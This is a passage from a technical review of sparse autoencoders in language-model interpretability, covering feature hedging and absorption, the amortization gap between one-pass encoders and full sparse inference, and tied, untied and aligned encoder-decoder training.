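The evidence from language models is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on Pythia-160M that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to the sizes of the word families and developed a new measure based on decoder directions. On word families not used to develop it, the new measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. This supports some link between the theory and trained dictionaries, but it comes from one model and one family of SAEs,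 and the researchers chose the new measure after the first had failed.

### Errors that leave the two directions in agreement

Zhang and colleagues also measured encoder-decoder cosines to check whether feature hedging could explain their results. They describe hedging as a mismatch between the two directions, and ruled it out because the median cosine was 0.94 in a sample of 50 latents, one per word family. (They also report a median of 0.014 for 1 minus the cosine, which would imply a median cosine of 0.99. One of the figures must be wrong, but the cosine is high either way.) However, hedging leaves the two directions in agreement, as Chanin and colleagues note in *Feature Hedging*, so a high cosine does not rule it out.

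Hedging occurs when an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated one, as in the single-latent experiment, where the latent mixed in about a quarter of the specific feature. With tied weights, no bias and no penalty, the best single direction d maximizes the average of (d·x)². In the experiment, x was p on 20% of inputs and p + c on 5%, so the best d points along p + 0.24c, which matches the observed quarter. Including some of c makes the reconstruction of p slightly worse but reduces the total error. The latent's encoder and decoder directions are identical, so their cosine is 1, even though neither is the direction of a feature.

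Increasing the L1 penalty did not remove the mixing in this experiment. The specific feature never occurred alone, so including it in the encoder did not make the latent fire more often. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent learned a negative component of the missing one, which the penalty also did not prevent. Increasing the penalty did remove the mixing when the features were only positively correlated, because mixing then made the latent fire on extra inputs, which the penalty discouraged.

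Adding latents to a trained SAE can separate hedging from absorption. If an old latent had mixed in a specific feature through hedging, and a new latent takes over that feature, both directions of the old latent should lose the feature's component. If the new latent instead absorbs part of the old latent's feature, only the old encoder direction should change. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured hedging by the change in the decoder directions. They once added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B. After further training, the new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the style of web pages. Among the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links, lost the most of the new latent's direction from its decoder direction.

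Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one, so the two can cancel. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each smaller group of latents acts like a narrow SAE. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, Chanin and colleagues weighted the small group's loss by 0.25, and the two errors roughly cancelled. When the three specific features occurred at very different rates, no single weight removed both errors for all three.

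Allowing too few active latents also mixes features, even if the SAE has a latent for each one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a form of hedging. They show it directly only in the decoder directions, but the encoder directions probably change in the same way. The table compares the errors with correct recovery of overlapping features.

| Situation | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Do they agree? | What makes it worse |
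|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features, correctly recovered | Tilts away from other features | Correct | No | More overlap among features that occur together |
| Absorption, general latent | Has a negative part of the specific feature | Correct | No | More latents, lower L0 |
| Absorption, specific latent | Correct | Includes part of the general feature | No | More latents, lower L0 |
| Hedging | Includes part of a missing feature | Includes the same part | Yes | Fewer latents |
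| Too few active latents | Probably as in the decoder | Includes parts of correlated features | Probably | Lower L0 |

When an SAE allows too few active latents, a latent can also pick up a negative amount of another feature. In a toy model where one feature was negatively correlated with four others, the latents for those four each picked up a negative component of that feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry, which could pick up a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely occur together. They prove that when an SAE allows fewer active latents than there are active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it from any starting point.

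Raising the L0 limit later in training does not fully correct the latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a toy SAE at an L0 of 2 and increased it to the correct value of 11, many latents remained wrong. An SAE that started at 20 and was lowered to 11 recovered the features.

Their warning sign is the average absolute cosine between the decoder directions of different latents, which was lowest at the correct L0 in the toy models. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for classifying text near that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. But in some SAEs the measure stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one.

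## What does a one-pass encoder get wrong that full sparse inference gets right?

Absorption can be optimal even without an encoder, but a one-pass encoder also introduces its own errors. It computes each latent's activation from a single projection of the input, while the best activation depends on which other latents help reconstruct that input.

### Full and amortized inference

Full sparse inference takes the dictionary D as given. For each activation x, it searches for the code z that minimizes

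½‖x − Dz‖² + λ·S(z)

which is the SAE's training loss with the weights held fixed (apart from the factor of ½ and the offset b_dec, which we can leave out here). Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from 2024, notes that finding the optimal sparse code is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but that many approximate methods work well in practice.

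Amortized inference replaces the search with one fixed function for all inputs. An SAE's encoder is such a function, and training spreads the computation needed to learn it over the whole dataset. The amortization gap is the average loss of the predicted codes minus the average loss of the best codes for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. More training can fix an undertrained encoder but not one that isn't expressive enough.

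The gap between a one-pass encoder and full sparse inference can be worth accepting because the encoder is much faster. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time and refits the strengths of all the chosen latents after each addition. For an ordinary dense SAE, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster.

### Three features in two dimensions

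With the two overlapping features used earlier, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the dual encoder recovers both strengths exactly. If we add a third feature, d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), the ideal encoder direction for latent 1 would need w·d₁ = 1 and w·d₂ = w·d₃ = 0. No such vector exists, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃.

The encoder therefore has to compromise. Since d₂ + d₃ = 1.2d₁, any w with w·d₁ = 1 must also satisfy

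w·d₂ + w·d₃ = 1.2

Tilting the encoder only moves cross-talk from one neighbour to the other. If features 1 and 2 often occur together and feature 3 is rare, the average error is lowest when the encoder for feature 1 cancels most of feature 2, so training may produce a direction near w = (1, −0.75). That direction gives feature 3 alone a score of 1.2, which is higher than its score for feature 1 alone.

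| Features present | Activation x | Projection on d₁ | Encoder score, w = (1, −0.75) | Full inference, latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at strength 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 3 | (1.6, −0.8) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1 |

The last column assumes an L1 penalty so small that it barely shrinks the strengths. A standard way to compute such codes is to start from z = 0 and repeat the update

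z ← ReLU(z + η(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ))

where η is a step size. The first step gives ReLU(η(Dᵀx − λ)), which is exactly a tied encoder with a negative bias. Every later step projects only what the current code has not yet explained, so latents that are already active lower the scores of latents that overlap with them.

For example, when only feature 3 is active, with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the first step sets latent 1 to 0.25 and latent 3 to 0.45. As latent 3 grows, it accounts for more of the activation, and latent 1 falls to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.14 on the next three steps. Latent 1 reaches zero on the tenth step, while latent 3 approaches 0.9, which is the true strength minus the penalty.

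In this small example we can write down the result of the search. With a negligible penalty and an activation (x₁, x₂), the strength of latent 1 is

z₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.75|x₂|)

When x₂ is positive, this is a projection onto (1, −0.75), the dual direction that cancels feature 2. When x₂ is negative, it is a projection onto (1, 0.75), which cancels feature 3. Full inference therefore uses a different encoder direction depending on which other latents are active, and a real dictionary has an enormous number of possible combinations.

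Full inference can also be wrong. If features 2 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (1.2, 0), and the search returns feature 1 at strength 1.2 because that code is sparser. The search is reliable only if the true code is also the sparsest one, which requires few active features and enough dimensions.

### Explaining away

Statisticians call this kind of dependence explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with wet grass, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the wet roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler.

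In their model, each feature is independently present or absent, and the activation x is the sum of the present features' directions plus random noise. They prove that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's, a single projection of x cannot give the correct probability that the feature is present for every x, whatever the weights, bias and scalar function applied to the score. The result doesn't require more features than dimensions, so it applies even where a dual encoder exists.

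When two features of length 1 have a positive overlap ρ and the noise has variance 1, the log odds that feature 1 is present are its projection d₁·x, plus a constant, minus a correction for feature 2. The correction is near 0 when feature 2 is almost certainly absent and approaches ρ when it is almost certainly present. Because the correction is a nonlinear function of a second projection, d₂·x, changing the direction of a single encoder vector cannot reproduce it.

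### What thresholds and competition repair

With a tied encoder, as in the two-feature example, a threshold removes weak false scores but not strong ones. With the tilted encoder, a threshold fails even when both features are equally strong. No threshold can reject feature 3 at strength 1 and keep feature 1 at strength 1, because feature 3's false score is higher than feature 1's true score.

TopK makes the latents compete, which helps when the weights are tied. On feature 3 alone, the three latents score 0.6, −0.28 and 1, so an SAE that keeps one latent keeps the right one. But TopK can keep the wrong latent if the encoder scores it too high. Suppose latent 1 has encoder direction (1, −0.75) and the other two have (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25), which score 1 on their own features and 0 on feature 1. The scores on feature 3 are then 1.2, −1 and 1, so the SAE keeps latent 1 and reconstructs (1.2,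 0) instead of (0.6, −0.8). The squared error is 1, the same as reconstructing nothing.

Competition also does not correct the strengths of the latents it selects. In the fourth row of the table, a tied TopK SAE that keeps two latents selects the right ones but overestimates both strengths.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the input contains only feature 3, this method picks latent 3, and nothing is left for latent 1 to reconstruct. According to the paper, the method can find the right latents even when decoder directions overlap heavily, as long as the heavy overlaps stay within small groups.

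It is still a greedy search. On the fourth row, it first picks latent 2 at 2.6, which leaves a residual of (0.64, −0.48). That residual projects more strongly onto d₃ (0.77) than onto d₁ (0.64), so the search wrongly picks latent 3 next. Subtracting contributions in sequence therefore corrects some of TopK's errors but does not match the full search.

### A lower bound on cross-talk

The compromise in the three-vector example is unavoidable whenever there are more latents than dimensions. If m latents in n dimensions each have an alignment score of 1, then the matrix M = WᵀD, which contains all the scores wᵢ·dⱼ, has 1s on its diagonal and the cross-talk between different latents everywhere else. The rank of M is at most n, because W and D each have only n rows.

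The squared entries of a matrix with rank at most n sum to at least its squared trace divided by n. To see this, let P be the matrix that projects onto the column space of M, so that PM = M. Then

trace(M) = trace(PM) = Σ PᵢⱼMᵢⱼ ≤ √(Σ Pᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a projection matrix, Σ Pᵢⱼ² equals its rank, which is at most n. Here the trace is m, so the squared entries of M sum to at least m²/n. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and averaging over the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives

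root-mean-square cross-talk ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

For three latents in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5. Tied encoders come close, at 0.52, while the three tilted encoders in the TopK example reach 0.76. For m = 16,384 and n = 768, the dimensions of the SAEs that Costa and Tolooshams trained, the bound is about 0.035.

Random unit directions used as both encoders and decoders would have a root-mean-square cross-talk of 1/√768, or 0.036. Even an ideal untied encoder could reduce this average over all pairs by only about 2%. But the bound weights every pair equally, while cross-talk matters only when the other latent is active. An encoder can therefore shift cross-talk onto pairs that rarely fire together, and trained encoders can keep it near zero for pairs that often do.

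If 40 features are active at strength 1 and their contributions have random signs, cross-talk of 0.035 per pair typically gives an inactive latent a false score of about 0.22. If these false scores follow a bell curve, about 190 of the 16,344 inactive latents score above 0.5 on each token. A threshold near 0.8 would remove nearly all of these false activations, but it would also remove any real feature with a strength of 0.5, so one-pass encoding loses weak features first.

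Search methods can recover features from far fewer dimensions than linear methods need. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the theoretical requirements for a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs roughly 920 dimensions, while linear recovery with a small error needs roughly 20,000. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are only rough. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between them, so an activation may contain the information even though no linear projection can extract it cleanly.

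### A proof that the amortization gap is not zero

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses the same rank limit to prove a theorem. The theorem assumes that features are sparse enough, and that there are enough dimensions, for a search to recover every code. If there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together, an encoder with one linear map and a nonlinear function must still get some codes wrong.

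The core of the proof is an argument about two features, i and j. When feature i occurs alone, the encoder gets its strength right only if wᵢ·dᵢ = 1. When both features occur at strength 1, it gets the strength of feature i right only if wᵢ·dᵢ + wᵢ·dⱼ = 1, so wᵢ·dⱼ must be 0. Applying this to every pair makes WᵀD the identity matrix, which has rank m. This is impossible because the rank of WᵀD cannot exceed n, which is smaller than m. The paper's proof uses ReLU, but this step also works for JumpReLU and TopK, since both leave the scores of active latents unchanged.

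The theorem assumes that any two features can occur together and that every code is recovered exactly. If some pairs never occur together, their cross-talk only has to stay below the threshold, and the contradiction may disappear. O'Neill and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can find the right latents with high probability on typical inputs if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem shows that the gap exists but does not estimate its size.

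O'Neill and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched each true feature to a latent and averaged the correlations between their activations, with 1 as a perfect score. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. An MLP still works in one pass, but its hidden layer lets it compute terms such as the |x₂| in the three-feature example.

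When the encoders used the true dictionary, the MLP again scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimizing the code separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, per-input optimization on the SAE's learned dictionary scored about the same as the SAE itself. Sparse coding, which used per-input optimization throughout training, scored more than 10% higher.

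The paper describes the feature strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half would be negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative strengths, but the search can, which may account for part of its advantage. This problem does not affect the comparison between the SAE and the MLP.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three encoders on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. The third, a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), ran 100 search steps for each batch.

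| Encoder | Normalized reconstruction error | Average active latents | Median interpretability (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (linear map and ReLU) | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | About 18.6, ignoring tiny values | About 0.6 |

The interpretability scores come from the explain-then-predict method described earlier, with GPT-4o in both roles. The MLP had a lower error with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain, although 22% of them never fired, compared with 11% for the SAE. This is evidence against the common worry that a more powerful encoder must produce less interpretable latents. The results don't show that full inference is better, because the LCA did no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the LCA's result to an unoptimized implementation and say the MLP's advantage still needs explaining. They did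 not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

A better search cannot help much if the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which some combinations of features never appeared during training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pairs feature 1 with feature 3. An encoder tilted to suit the training combinations is likely to fail on the new ones, just as the direction (1, −0.75) fails when feature 3 appears.

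With the true dictionary, the search algorithm FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations in a simple classification task, even with 10,000 features. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA, while keeping the SAE's own dictionary, did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features. Many of the decoder directions were substantially wrong. More training data didn't close the gap for SAEs, but a method that combined search with dictionary learning improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 on the correlation measure once it had 1,000 samples. In larger problems, this method also failed to learn a good dictionary.

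Inference and dictionary learning are hard to separate, because training updates the decoder using the codes that the encoder produces. Vafaii and colleagues argue that errors in the codes can lead to a worse dictionary, which limits any later search. Their method has no encoder and runs a search for every input. With 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it matched Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting concepts after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. However, the method also changes how the dictionary learns, so not all of the improvement comes from inference.

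On real activations, the advantage of search is smaller. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets, using Gemma 2 2B. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on codes from search with a dictionary learned alongside it, 94.6% on codes from a TopK SAE and 95.6% on the raw activations. These tests did not include new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the largest difference.

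*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes feature absorption, feature splitting and latents that never fire to the shared encoder. It reports that these problems became significantly milder when the SAE relied less on amortized inference. The encoder may well make them worse, but if absorption is also optimal without an encoder, amortization cannot be its only cause.

Full inference gives the best code for a given dictionary, but its powerful search might find features that the language model does not use. Google DeepMind's update repeats this concern from Anthropic, which is based partly on the model itself being unlikely to run an iterative search. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a model's activations result from many layers of computation, so limiting the encoder to one linear step is too restrictive.

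### Three sets of inputs for one latent

For any latent, we can distinguish the inputs on which its encoder fires, the inputs with a large projection on its decoder direction, and the inputs on which full inference uses it. In the table of three features, the projections of all five inputs on d₁ meet a cutoff of 0.5. The encoder fires on four of them, and full inference uses latent 1 only on the three that contain feature 1.

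In that example, the encoder's score is never lower than the strength from full inference, so the encoder produces false positives but no false negatives. Raising its threshold above 1.2 would stop it from firing on feature 3 at strength 1, but would also make it miss feature 1 at strength 1.

Google DeepMind compared the encoder's activations in trained SAEs with codes computed from the same dictionary by gradient pursuit, an approximate search similar to matching pursuit. For one interpretable latent, in an SAE with about 40 active latents per input, the two methods gave highly correlated activations when the latent was strongly active, but weak activations were barely correlated. The search also often chose different latents than the encoder did.

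Interference would produce this pattern, since cross-talk of a fixed size matters more for a weak score. But the detailed comparison covers a single latent, and the team could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the two methods detect differently. Linear encoders also tend to produce many small activations, while gradient pursuit usually assigns larger values to the latents it uses. Gradient pursuit preserved more of the language model's performance at a given sparsity, but the researchers saw no obvious difference in interpretability when they inspected a few latents by hand.

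*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to comparing the latents the encoder picks with those full inference would pick. It used an SAE with a sparse, structured dictionary and a one-shot version of matching pursuit, which picks all its latents at once based on the input's projections onto the decoder directions. The trained encoder and the one-shot method agreed on roughly 82% of the active latents. Refitting the strengths by least squares lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. But the one-shot method doesn't subtract each chosen latent's contribution before choosing the next, so it cannot explain anything away during selection. Its agreement with the encoder is therefore not evidence that the encoder picks the same latents as full inference.

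## Can training make the two directions agree, and should it?

Training can make the two directions identical by tying the weights, but the evidence so far doesn't favour this for SAEs on language models. Tying removes absorption in simple toy models, but it also rules out the encoders that handle overlapping features correctly. A looser constraint fixes only the alignment score at 1. This improves reconstruction and leaves almost no dead latents (latents that never fire), but the two directions can still be very different, and absorption remains possible.

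### Why tying removes absorption in toy models

The earlier example of a general feature p and a specific feature c shows why tying the weights removed absorption in the toy models of Chanin and colleagues. In the absorbed solution, the general latent writes p and the specific one writes (p + c)/√2. If each latent also has to read with the direction it writes, the general latent scores 1 on both p and p + c. No bias or threshold can then keep it on for p and off for p + c, so the SAE reconstructs p + c as 2p + c.

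This argument works for ReLU and JumpReLU, where each latent fires or stays off regardless of the others. In a TopK SAE that allows only one active latent, absorption is possible even with tied weights. On p, the general latent scores 1 and the specific one 0.71, so TopK keeps the general latent. On p + c, the specific latent scores 1.41 and the general one 1, so TopK keeps the specific latent. Both reconstructions are exact, whereas an SAE with the correct directions p and c could not reconstruct p + c exactly with a single active latent.

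A tied ReLU SAE can also mix the two features by using the directions (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2. Because these directions are perpendicular, the SAE reconstructs both inputs exactly.

| Input | Activations with directions p and c | Activations with the rotated pair | L1 penalty, p and c | L1 penalty, rotated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| p + c | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

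If the specific feature is present in a fraction f of the general feature's occurrences, the average penalty is 1 + f for the correct pair and 1.41 for the rotated pair, so the rotated pair has the lower penalty once f exceeds 0.41. Its first latent fires on p but not on p + c, as in absorption, although its encoder-decoder cosine is 1. In the toy models of Chanin and colleagues, f was 0.2, so the correct pair had the lower penalty. Tying may work less well for a general feature that occurs mostly as one specific case.

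### Too many latents or too few

*Broken Latents*, a later post from the same research group, varied the number of latents. With four independent, perpendicular features and eight latents, an untied SAE learned a duplicate latent and an unnecessary latent for two features occurring together. The tied SAE learned the four features, and its other latents died. The tied SAE also recovered the features when two of them could occur only with a third.

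Tying stopped working when there were fewer latents than features. In a model with 20 perpendicular features and five latents, a general feature with no latent of its own was active whenever either of two specific features was. The tied latent for each specific feature included some of the general feature and a negative amount of the other specific feature, which kept the two latents perpendicular. If each latent is its own feature plus ε times the general feature minus δ times the other specific feature, their inner product is ε² − 2δ, which is zero when δ = ε²/2.

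This is a form of hedging, which tying does nothing to prevent. Chanin and colleagues think SAEs on language models almost certainly have fewer latents than there are features, so this failure matters more for these SAEs than the case with spare latents.

*Broken Latents* also proposes a repair. A latent that mixes features fires strongly on its main feature and weakly on the others, so its activations form several peaks. The repair penalizes a latent for any overlap with activations on which it fires below 70% of its recent maximum. The penalty restored the correct latents in the toy model when the general feature had no latent of its own. It has not worked well on language models, possibly because the peaks overlap there.

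### Tied SAEs on language models

Brzozowski and Chung trained tied SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Tying reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction on both models.

There is much less evidence on absorption. *Broken Latents* reports absorption, or something like it, in tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, but gives no scores. Brzozowski and Chung give no absorption scores for their tied SAEs either. Even so, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites Chanin and colleagues' toy result, that tying can prevent absorption, as one reason for tying its SAEs' weights.

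### The dispute over untying

Critics of untied weights argue that separate directions let an SAE become sparser through degenerate solutions. In the toy models, absorption occurred only when the encoder and decoder directions differed. On this view, Nanda's median cosine of 0.5 shows that the two directions learn different things, but absorption would also make them differ. Greater sparsity is not an argument for untying either, because some of it may come from general latents that fail to fire. Features such as "noun" are present on a large share of tokens, so an accurate code may be less sparse than the one an untied SAE learns.

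Defenders of untied weights reply that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real activations, and that the latents of untied SAEs are mostly interpretable and useful anyway. They also consider the toy models too simple and symmetrical to show the benefit of a separate encoder. An untied encoder can subtract the evidence for one feature from its score for another, which a tied encoder cannot do.

For the two overlapping features from the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), untying gives the correct solution and tying doesn't. An untied SAE can use the features as its decoder directions and their duals as its encoder directions, and it then reconstructs every combination exactly. When either feature is present alone at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 1, which is the lowest that any two decoder directions of length 1 can achieve with exact reconstruction.

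A tied SAE with the same two directions fails when both features are present, because both latents score 1.6 instead of 1 when each feature has strength 1. To reconstruct every combination exactly without a bias, the tied directions have to be perpendicular, and the pair with the lowest sparsity penalty is (1, 0) and (0, 1) or its mirror image. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruction is exact, but the first latent fires at 1 on feature 1 and at 0.6 on feature 2, and the second latent's direction matches neither feature.

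*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyzes tying in a toy model where features are perpendicular and each latent's encoder and decoder directions are simple sums of them. It proves that for any SAE in which every latent tracks one feature, there is a tied SAE of the same size that does at least as well on both reconstruction and sparsity.

The case for tying relies on toy models whose features are perpendicular or overlap by only about 0.1, while the evidence for separate directions comes mainly from language models. There, Costa and Tolooshams found that untied encoders cancel cross-talk between latents that fire together. But the overlaps between those latents may partly come from the SAE itself, and better reconstruction doesn't prove that the dictionary is better.

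A direct test would train tied and untied SAEs on the same language model, match them for sparsity, and compare absorption rates and interpretability scores. None of these studies did that. The case for tying language-model SAEs is weak until someone shows that it reduces absorption in them, because tying is already known to worsen reconstruction.

### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung propose a looser constraint. Aligned training leaves each latent's encoder and decoder directions separate but forces the alignment score w·d to be exactly 1. It does this by building the encoder direction from two vectors that training can change freely, the decoder direction d and an extra vector a:

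1. Start from a and add some multiple of the decoder direction, so that w = a + αd.
2. Require w·d = 1, which means a·d + α‖d‖² = 1.
3. Solve for the multiple, which gives α = (1 − a·d)/‖d‖².

The encoder direction is therefore

w = a + ((1 − a·d)/‖d‖²) d

For d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), the inner product a·d is 0.6, so α = 0.4 and w = (1.24, 0.32). The alignment score is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1, and the cosine between w and d is 0.78.

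The formula adds d/‖d‖² to the part of a that is perpendicular to d, so the part of a along d has no effect. If the perpendicular part is zero and d has length 1, the result is a tied latent. Aligned training therefore includes tied SAEs with decoder directions of length 1 as a special case. The method has no settings to tune and adds no term to the loss.

An alignment score of 1 also makes ablation cleaner. If a ReLU latent fires at z and a researcher subtracts its contribution, zd, from the activation, encoding the result gives the latent a new score of z − z(w·d), which is zero when w·d = 1. Supporters of tied weights have cited this property in favor of tying, but it requires only w·d = 1, not identical directions.

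Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on 50 million tokens, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

| Measure | Result of aligned training compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better at matched sparsity for ReLU SAEs on both models and at all three sizes; better for TopK and BatchTopK at low sparsity |
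| Dead latents | Near zero, against about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents |
| Stability across random seeds | Decoder directions from separate runs match more closely |
| Spurious-correlation removal, Pythia-160M | Better at every sparsity level |
| Spurious-correlation removal, Gemma 2 2B | Slightly worse up to about 110 active latents per token, better above that |

Aligned training still improved reconstruction and reduced dead latents with 500 million tokens on Gemma, where the aligned SAEs also reconstructed better than existing SAEs from the SAEBench collection. Aligned training also worked well with p-annealing, a method that gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to counting active latents. On Pythia, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, and adding aligned training reduced this to near zero. P-annealing alone was slightly better on one reconstruction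 measure at the highest sparsity levels.

In the spurious-correlation test, researchers first train a classifier to predict, for example, a person's profession from latents, using texts in which profession and gender are correlated. They then switch off the latents that represent gender and measure whether the classifier improves on texts in which the two are not correlated. A high score means the SAE has separated the two concepts.

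On Gemma, the advantage of alignment grew as more latents were active. This contradicts Brzozowski and Chung's interpretation that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective. Standard training was slightly better on Gemma with fewer than 100 active latents per token, a range that includes many public SAEs.

Their explanation for the improved stability is also doubtful. They argue that the constraint removes the encoder's freedom to rotate relative to the decoder. But the constraint is a single equation per latent, and an encoder direction on Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so 2,303 degrees of freedom remain. The constraint doesn't strictly prevent dead latents either. It stops the encoder direction from shrinking to zero, but a latent with a very negative bias can be perfectly aligned and still never fire. The improvements were measured, but their cause is still unknown.

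### What an alignment score of 1 still allows

Aligned training removes latents whose alignment scores are near 0, but it allows almost every other source of mismatch discussed so far. The table applies both constraints to the earlier examples, using decoder directions of length 1.

| Solution | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Alignment score | Cosine | Possible with tied weights? | Possible with aligned training? |
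|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular feature, recovered | p | p | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Overlapping feature, dual encoder | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Absorption, general latent | p − c | p | 1 | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| Absorption, specific latent | √2c | (p + c)/√2 | 1 | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| Hedging | 0.97p + 0.23c | 0.97p + 0.23c | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Failed latent | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | No | No |

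An absorbed pair of latents satisfies the constraint because its encoder directions are the duals of its decoder directions, which makes both alignment scores 1. Partial absorption satisfies it too. The general latent has encoder direction p − δc and decoder direction p, and the specific latent has encoder direction c and decoder direction c + δp, so both scores are 1 for every δ from 0 to 1. Training can therefore move from the correct solution (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1) without violating the constraint, and the L1 penalty falls as δ increases.

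Aligned training might still change how often absorption happens, since it affects the course of training as well as which solutions are possible at the end. SAEBench includes an absorption test, but Brzozowski and Chung report only reconstruction, dead latents, stability and spurious-correlation removal.

The constraint also makes the alignment score useless for separating good latents from bad ones, because every latent in an aligned SAE scores 1. In ordinary SAEs, latents with scores near 1 tended to be easier to rediscover and somewhat easier to interpret, but forcing the score to 1 does not guarantee those qualities. Brzozowski and Chung do not report interpretability scores for their aligned SAEs.

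### Penalties on the size of the weights

A milder approach is to add a penalty that favours agreement without requiring it. None of the studies here tried the most direct version, which would reward a high cosine between the two directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests an indirect version, an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. Its SAEs for language models start with tied weights, and their decoder directions are kept at length 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

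Such a penalty should shrink encoder components in directions where activations barely vary, because these components now add to the loss without improving reconstruction. A tilt that cancels real interference should partly remain, because it does improve reconstruction.

The results only partly fit this prediction. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty produced a small group of latents with high cosines, which accounted for most of the reconstruction. On Pythia-70M, TopK SAEs developed a similar group, but most of the other latents died. In one SAE, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained alive, meaning their encoder-decoder cosine was above 0.1. In BatchTopK SAEs the cosines shifted downwards, which the prediction does not explain.

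The surviving TopK latents were more reproducible. About 35% of them had matching encoder and decoder directions in SAEs trained from other random seeds, up from less than 2% without the penalty. Steering also succeeded more often, in 13.0% of attempts compared with 6.3%. But the 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE, because the automated method could not produce a valid explanation for them. If every attempt with those latents had failed, the success rate would be 8.0%.

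The paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. Comparison with an unpenalized SAE of about 1,500 latents would test this, but the paper leaves it to future work. Without it, the gains are weak evidence that agreement between the two directions itself helps.

### Removing the decoder

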